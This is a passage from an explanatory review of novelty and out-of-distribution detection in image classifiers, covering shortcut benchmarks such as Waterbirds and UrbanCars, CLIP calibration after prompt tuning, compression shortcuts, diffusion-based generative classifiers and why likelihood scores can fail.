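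Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD against 11 other scores on five collections, using a ResNet-50 without further training. Waterbirds and CelebA had correlations of 90%, and the CelebA task was now to recognise blond hair. UrbanCars has city and country cars pasted onto matching backgrounds beside a matching object, and its OOD images have the background and the object but no car. Animals MetaCoCo has 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water, with two kinds held out as novel in each round. The last collection uses Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs of ImageNet shortcuts, such as a bird feeder, without the class object. The table gives AUROC.

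| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | ImageNet shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.623 | 0.460 | 0.385 | 0.797 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.578 | 0.918 | 0.629 | 0.584 |
| KNN | 0.986 | 0.545 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.774 |
| SPROD | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 0.853 |

SPROD had the best average of all the scores, 0.850 compared with 0.803 for KNN. Confidence fell below chance on CelebA and UrbanCars, so an empty city street usually got higher confidence than a picture of a car. Bald men remained hard for every score, and even SPROD had an FPR95 of 93.7% on them.

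On Waterbirds, though, the prototypes added almost nothing, since KNN, which makes no allowance for shortcuts, scored only 0.002 lower. Much of the high AUROC probably comes from the unchanged features, because Zohrabi and colleagues found that training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. SPROD's 0.988 is therefore weak evidence that it can correct a network whose features encode the shortcut. The images may also have been easy to separate because the familiar ones contain a cut-out bird and the OOD ones are untouched photographs, so a score could respond to the edges of the cut-out.

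KNN and SPROD both averaged 1.00 to two decimals across the five collections on ordinary OOD images, so those images could not have shown any difference between the two methods.

### What a repair does for the fox

Removing a shortcut seems to help with novel objects that have no core features, though the gains in trained networks are modest. Reweighting on Waterbirds, for example, increased AUROC. Ahmed and colleagues also report significant improvements on three synthetic datasets when known backgrounds appeared with different objects. Their method found groups of pictures without using background labels, and they trained networks to behave consistently across those groups.

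Animals MetaCoCo is the closest of these tests to the case of a fox on a sofa. If foxes are held out, the known classes may still include dogs and wolves, which share many of a fox's core features and appear in the same kinds of setting. SPROD's lead over confidence was 0.024 on this test, compared with 0.365 on Waterbirds and 0.589 on UrbanCars. SPROD's FPR95 was 70.1%, so most of the new animals passed as known ones.

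The two-by-two design predicts this result if shared core features cause most of the remaining errors. But Animals MetaCoCo also has weaker correlations and 24 known classes instead of two, and confidence tends to do better with more classes. Either difference could have reduced SPROD's advantage. The network may also have seen some of the held-out animals in its earlier training, which would make them easier to detect.

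Repairing a shortcut could make detection worse for a new animal on a new background. The idealised background classifier rejects a fox on snow because its training images contained no snow. If training makes it rely on ears instead of sofas, it labels the fox "cat" with a confidence of 0.982. The repaired classifier is much better at recognising cats in new places, but it now accepts an animal it used to reject. None of these studies reports detection separately for this combination, so we don't know how often this happens in practice.

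Removing the background may also discard useful information. *BackMix* (2025) is a training method that estimates which parts of a picture are background and mixes in backgrounds from other pictures. In experiments, it helped little when each class had its own fixed background, such as parachutes in the sky or container ships at sea, because the background still predicts the class at test time.

To separate the causes, researchers could cut out cats, dogs, teapots and foxes and paste each of them onto photographs of sofas, grass and snow, so that every picture has the same kind of edges. They would train networks on the cats and dogs, varying how strongly each animal is correlated with a background, with and without a repair, and report the confidence for each combination. The difference in confidence between teapots on sofas and teapots on snow would measure the shortcut. Comparing confidence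 on foxes and cats, both on snow, would show how well the network tells a new animal from a known one when there is no sofa in the picture.

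## Do larger models and broader pre-training change the answer?

Most of the networks in these experiments were trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset. Many engineers now start with a network pre-trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, then adapt it to their own classes. This pre-training could help a cat-and-dog classifier recognize the fox as novel, because a network trained on many kinds of animals may have features that distinguish foxes from cats.

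### Features the known classes never required

The small classifier of cats and trucks gave a dog a confidence of 0.9997, partly because it had no feature for a long muzzle. Suppose pre-training adds that feature, with a value of 4 for dogs and 0 for cats and trucks. The last layer may give it a weight of zero, as it did with the feature for translucent surfaces, and the dog's confidence then stays at 0.9997. But if every feature has a variance of 1, the dog's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average cat rises from 4 to 20, which is now more than the half-hidden cat's 13. Richer features can also improve scores based on logits, as Dietterich and Guyer found when they trained on eighty extra classes.

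Li and colleagues tested how far scale helps by comparing twelve networks, ranging in size from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained without labels on internet-scale data. Their linear oracle, which trains on both familiar and unknown images, got better at separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD as the networks grew, but only very slowly. Its error was still over 5% with the largest network, though a nonlinear rule might reduce it.

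Real detectors did worse than the oracle at every size, even when Li and colleagues used the best of six scores for each network. As in the smaller networks, much of the gap came from irrelevant feature directions. Large networks therefore contain information about novelty that the usual scores miss.

With confidence as the score, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77% for the ResNet-50 and 56% for the large DINOv2 network. On Textures, it was 66% and 48%, respectively. These improvements are substantial, but the DINOv2 network still classed more than half of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD as familiar.

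Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks with different designs and pre-training. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, the networks' ability to detect new classes rose nearly linearly with their accuracy. Above that level, networks with similar accuracy differed much more on ImageNet-OOD, depending on their pre-training data. For some of the best networks, that data included the supposedly new classes.

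### New to the list or new to the network?

With a small training set, "novel" has a fairly clear meaning, because the training pictures show only the listed classes. Broad pre-training makes the meaning less clear. A fox is a new class for a classifier of cats and dogs, but its pre-training data may have included thousands of foxes.

Someone sorting pictures of cats and dogs needs a network to reject every other animal, and earlier training on foxes helps it do that. This training is a problem when researchers treat success at rejecting foxes as evidence of how the network handles objects it was never trained on. A network that rejects foxes because it was trained on many of them might still accept as a cat or dog an animal that was missing from its pre-training data.

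When training data are public, researchers can test how much a network's performance on drawings depends on drawings in its training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) did this for ImageNet by keeping only pictures that a filter classified as natural photographs. Networks trained on these pictures performed about as well on drawings and other renditions as networks trained on random ImageNet samples of the same size. ImageNet apparently contains too few drawings to make much difference, so drawings are a real appearance shift for a network trained on it.

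The same can't be assumed for CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and trained to match pictures with their captions. Its training data came from the web and are not public. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) therefore trained new models of the same kind on a public dataset, after removing pictures that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's pictures were. The models lost little performance and still did far better on shifted images than ImageNet networks with comparable accuracy. Near-copies of the test images therefore don't explain CLIP's robust recognition. But the test covered known classes in unfamiliar forms, and removing near-copies of a fox photograph leaves many other fox photographs in the training data.

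When a model's training data are secret, outsiders cannot check whether an object was in them. It is safer to test the model on objects that did not exist when the data were collected, such as a newly designed machine.

### Matching a picture to a list of names

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. An image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, write the logit of class $c$ as a scaled similarity, which for CLIP is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

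$$z_c(x) = \tau \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_c)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ is the text encoder, $t_c$ is the phrase for class $c$, and $\tau$ is usually 100. A softmax over the listed names gives the probabilities, so anyone can change the classes by typing different names.

Some invented similarities show what this means for novelty detection. The known classes are cat and dog, and the last column shows what happens when "fox" joins the list as an extra name:

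| Picture | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "fox" | Confidence with two names | Probability of "fox" with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Fox | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Teapot | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

With two names, the model is equally confident about the fox and the teapot. The largest similarity to a known class, which works like the maximum logit, clearly separates the teapot from the cat but separates the fox from the cat much less well. Adding the name "fox" lets the model identify the fox almost perfectly but doesn't help with the teapot. Extra names can therefore let the model use knowledge from pre-training that the original list leaves out, but someone has to guess which names will be needed. Networks trained with an extra class for unknown objects have a similar weakness.

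Names also cause errors. *From What to How* (2025) looked for parts of CLIP's internal representation that contributed unexpectedly to confident predictions on ImageNet classes, and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Others came from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", from text in the image, or from shortcuts.

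The study then measured how well CLIP separated pictures of a class from misleading ones, including 50 shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP was more robust to shortcuts than linear classifiers, but much worse with writing and ambiguous names. Larger versions did better, and more detailed phrases helped, especially against writing.

### Letting the model decline

Adding the phrase "none of these" to CLIP's list might not solve the problem. CLIP compares the phrase with the picture as it would any other caption, and there is no reason to expect the phrase's vector to lie near the vector of every picture whose subject is missing from the list.

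Models that answer in words, such as LLaVA, could in principle reply that no label fits. To test this, researchers would have to show a model the same picture of a fox with two lists of labels, one that contains "fox" and one that doesn't, and allow it to decline both times. If they used only the second list, a model that always declines would get a perfect score. Suppose a model declines 80 of 100 pictures when the right label is missing, but also 30 of 100 when it is present. The first figure alone would overstate the model's ability because it leaves out the 30 pictures the model was wrong to decline.

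Most tests of these models don't measure whether they recognize an image as novel. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), for example, included LLaVA and a similar model, MiniGPT4, but had them choose among 20 easily confused animal names. Their accuracy on this task doesn't show what they would do if every name were wrong.

### Confidence after tuning on some of the classes

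Engineers often tune CLIP on a few labelled pictures to make it more accurate for a particular task. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* examines how this affects its confidence on other classes. The study split the classes of 11 datasets into base and new ones, and tuned CLIP with 16 pictures of each base class. The new classes were left out only during tuning. At test time, their names were among the labels CLIP could choose from, so a correct answer was always available.

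The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for CLIP without tuning and for five of the seven tuning methods:

| Method | ECE, base classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| CoOp | 3.0% | 13.8% |
| CoCoOp | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| MaPLe | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| ProGrad | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| PromptSRC | 3.8% | 3.8% |

CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from the base classes. These vectors made calibration slightly better on those classes but three times worse on the new ones. On a texture dataset, CoOp's new-class predictions with a confidence around 0.9 had an accuracy 42 percentage points below their confidence.

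Wang and colleagues conclude that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. Their averages support this less broadly than the wording suggests, because four of the seven methods had slightly lower error on new classes than the model without tuning. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the tuning works.

They trace the overconfidence to the text vectors. Tuning with CoOp moved the vectors for new class names away from those for base class names, and the further away a vector was, the higher the confidence tended to be. Temperature scaling couldn't correct both groups. A temperature fitted on base classes left CoOp's error on new classes at 13.0%. One fitted on new classes reduced that error to 7.6% but raised the error on base classes from 3.0% to 13.1%.

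Their remedy, distance-aware calibration, uses a different scale for each predicted name. It measures the average distance $d$ from that name to its five nearest base names before tuning, and the same distance $d'$ after tuning, then multiplies the logits by

$$\gamma = \frac{e^{-d'}}{e^{-d}} = e^{-(d'-d)}$$

If the distance grows from 0.6 to 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.74. A logit gap of 4 shrinks to 2.96, and with two classes the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.95. This scaling reduced CoOp's average error on new classes to 7.0% without using any pictures of them. It requires the names of the new classes, so it doesn't help with a picture of a fox if "fox" isn't on the list.

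### Polar bears on grass

Captions from the web cover many more settings than ImageNet, so training on them could keep a model from learning some of ImageNet's shortcuts, but it could also teach the model new ones. To look for new shortcuts, Wang and colleagues' CounterAnimal study used recent iNaturalist photographs of ImageNet animals, with backgrounds labelled by hand. For each animal, the researchers compared one CLIP model's accuracy on its best and worst backgrounds, and kept the animal if the difference was over five percentage points. This left 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The model correctly labelled 98% of the polar bears on snow, but only 71% of those on grass.

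That model's results are exaggerated because the photographs were chosen based on its own mistakes, so other CLIP models are a fairer test. The table below gives accuracy for five of them. ViT-B/16 is the smallest design and ViT-bigG/14 is the largest. LAION-2B contains about two billion captioned pictures, while DataComp-1B and DFN-2B were filtered more strictly.

| Network | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop in points |
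|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Larger networks and those trained on better-filtered data had smaller drops in accuracy, whereas adding more pictures helped little. The study takes this as evidence that larger models are more robust. But although the largest LAION-2B network made fewer errors than the smallest on both backgrounds, the harder background multiplied its errors by 1.9, compared with 1.7 for the smallest.

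Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models on these photographs. This doesn't show that they rely less on backgrounds in general, because the test consists of cases where a CLIP model did badly. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. The first CLIP model's accuracy on vultures fell from 88% against the sky to 42% in trees, but the birds' pose also differs, since their wings are usually spread in the sky and not in trees. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) concludes that viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species cause most of the errors. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested OCCAM, a method that separates objects from their backgrounds, and found that the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two strong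 CLIP models hardly changed. Background can't be the only cause for those models, although it may matter more for others.

### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Cameras and image compression leave faint patterns in the pixels that can correlate with the subject of the picture. In a large set of web pictures, for example, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn to use these patterns.

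They assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings to each ImageNet class. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of ImageNet in which a chosen share of the pictures had their class's setting and the rest had a random one. As this share grew, the features contained more information about the compression. At high shares, accuracy on the original test pictures fell significantly. But accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between class and compression, so an ordinary test set from the same source would have hidden the problem.

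To measure the effect on recognition, they labelled each test picture by its nearest neighbours among the training pictures. In one condition, the training pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture, and all others had a different one. The other condition reversed this. A larger difference in accuracy between the two conditions meant that the compression interfered more. This difference grew with the strength of the link.

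Natural correlations in the data have a similar but weaker effect. ImageNet-21K is larger than ImageNet-1K but has a slightly stronger correlation between compression and class, and networks trained on it were more sensitive to compression. Models trained on captions also became more sensitive when the researchers chose pictures whose topics were more strongly linked to camera settings.

DINOv2 is among the least sensitive networks. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is because it doesn't learn from labels or captions. Its training also blurs pictures and changes or removes their colours. Adding these changes to ordinary ImageNet training made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive and raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Part of this gain may be unrelated to cameras, since a network trained on grey pictures should do better on black-and-white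 sketches.

None of these experiments includes new classes, but they give a reason to distrust some novelty tests. If the familiar and unknown pictures come from websites that compress images differently, a score based on features sensitive to compression could separate them regardless of the objects they show.

### Classifiers that model the whole picture

A larger network with the usual loss can still stop learning once a shortcut gives it confident, correct answers. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed the task instead. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the picture. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the picture given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

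$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

The image classifiers were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. To classify a photograph of a bird, the program adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise, once assuming the label is "waterbird" and once assuming it is "landbird". It repeats this with several noise samples and chooses the label with the lower average error. To do well in training, the model has to account for the bird as well as the background.

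They trained all the image models from scratch and chose settings without using any information about the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in the worst group or on the new data:

| Test | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair), worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 27.5% | 35.8% |

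The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the baseline is low. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% with ordinary training of a ResNet-50, probably because their network started from pretrained weights. On CelebA, a simple class-balancing method reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier.

Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds than smaller ones, which suggests that size doesn't explain the difference, even though the diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary network only 26 million. In a test on text comments that used the same architecture for both approaches, accuracy in the worst group rose from 35.7% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%.

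Li, Kumar and Pathak also show in a simple simulation that the advantage depends on the data. When the core feature varied little within each class, a linear generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both usual and unusual examples. They also call diffusion classifiers impractically slow at present, because the model has to process every picture several times for each class.

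Bayes' rule still divides the probability among the known classes, so a generative classifier can assign a fox to one of them with high confidence. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it also computes the denominator of the formula, $p(x)$, which is the probability of the picture under the model and looks like a natural familiarity score. None of the five benchmarks contained new classes, so the study doesn't test this use of $p(x)$.

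### A likely picture can still be novel

Li and colleagues tested this kind of score by measuring how well a diffusion model trained on ImageNet removed noise from other pictures. The score worked reasonably well for iNaturalist but failed badly for Textures. The model could often reconstruct textures accurately although it had never trained on them. Earlier studies they cite found that other generative models assigned higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID ones.

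A model can be good at classification and still be bad at novelty detection. Suppose its reconstruction error on a cat photograph is 0.10 with the label "cat" and 0.12 with "dog", while its errors on a piece of striped cloth are 0.05 and 0.06. It classifies the cat correctly because 0.10 is the lower of the two errors for that picture, however easy the picture is to reconstruct. Novelty detection compares errors across pictures, so the cloth's lower errors make it look more familiar than the cat.

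A more accurate model would not necessarily fix this. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and novel values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values ranks values closer to 0 as more familiar, whether they are positive or negative, and reaches an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, ranks lower values as more familiar and reaches 0.92, because the novel values happen to lie above the familiar ones. Nobody could learn that from the familiar values alone.

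The conflict also appeared with real features. Li and colleagues took the model behind Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its measured covariance with a much cruder one. As they did so, the model fitted ImageNet features less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

A picture can also have high likelihood without being typical. Suppose a picture consists of 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The most likely picture is 0 everywhere, yet nearly every picture drawn this way has a vector length close to 100. A score based on length would reject the all-zero picture as novel, but a score based on the average of the numbers would accept it, because that average is close to 0 in typical pictures too.

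The choice of score therefore depends on which differences should count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model that tracks breeds will give every dog a much higher novelty score than any cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals would have to make the model ignore breeds, and the pictures alone don't determine that breeds are the detail to ignore.
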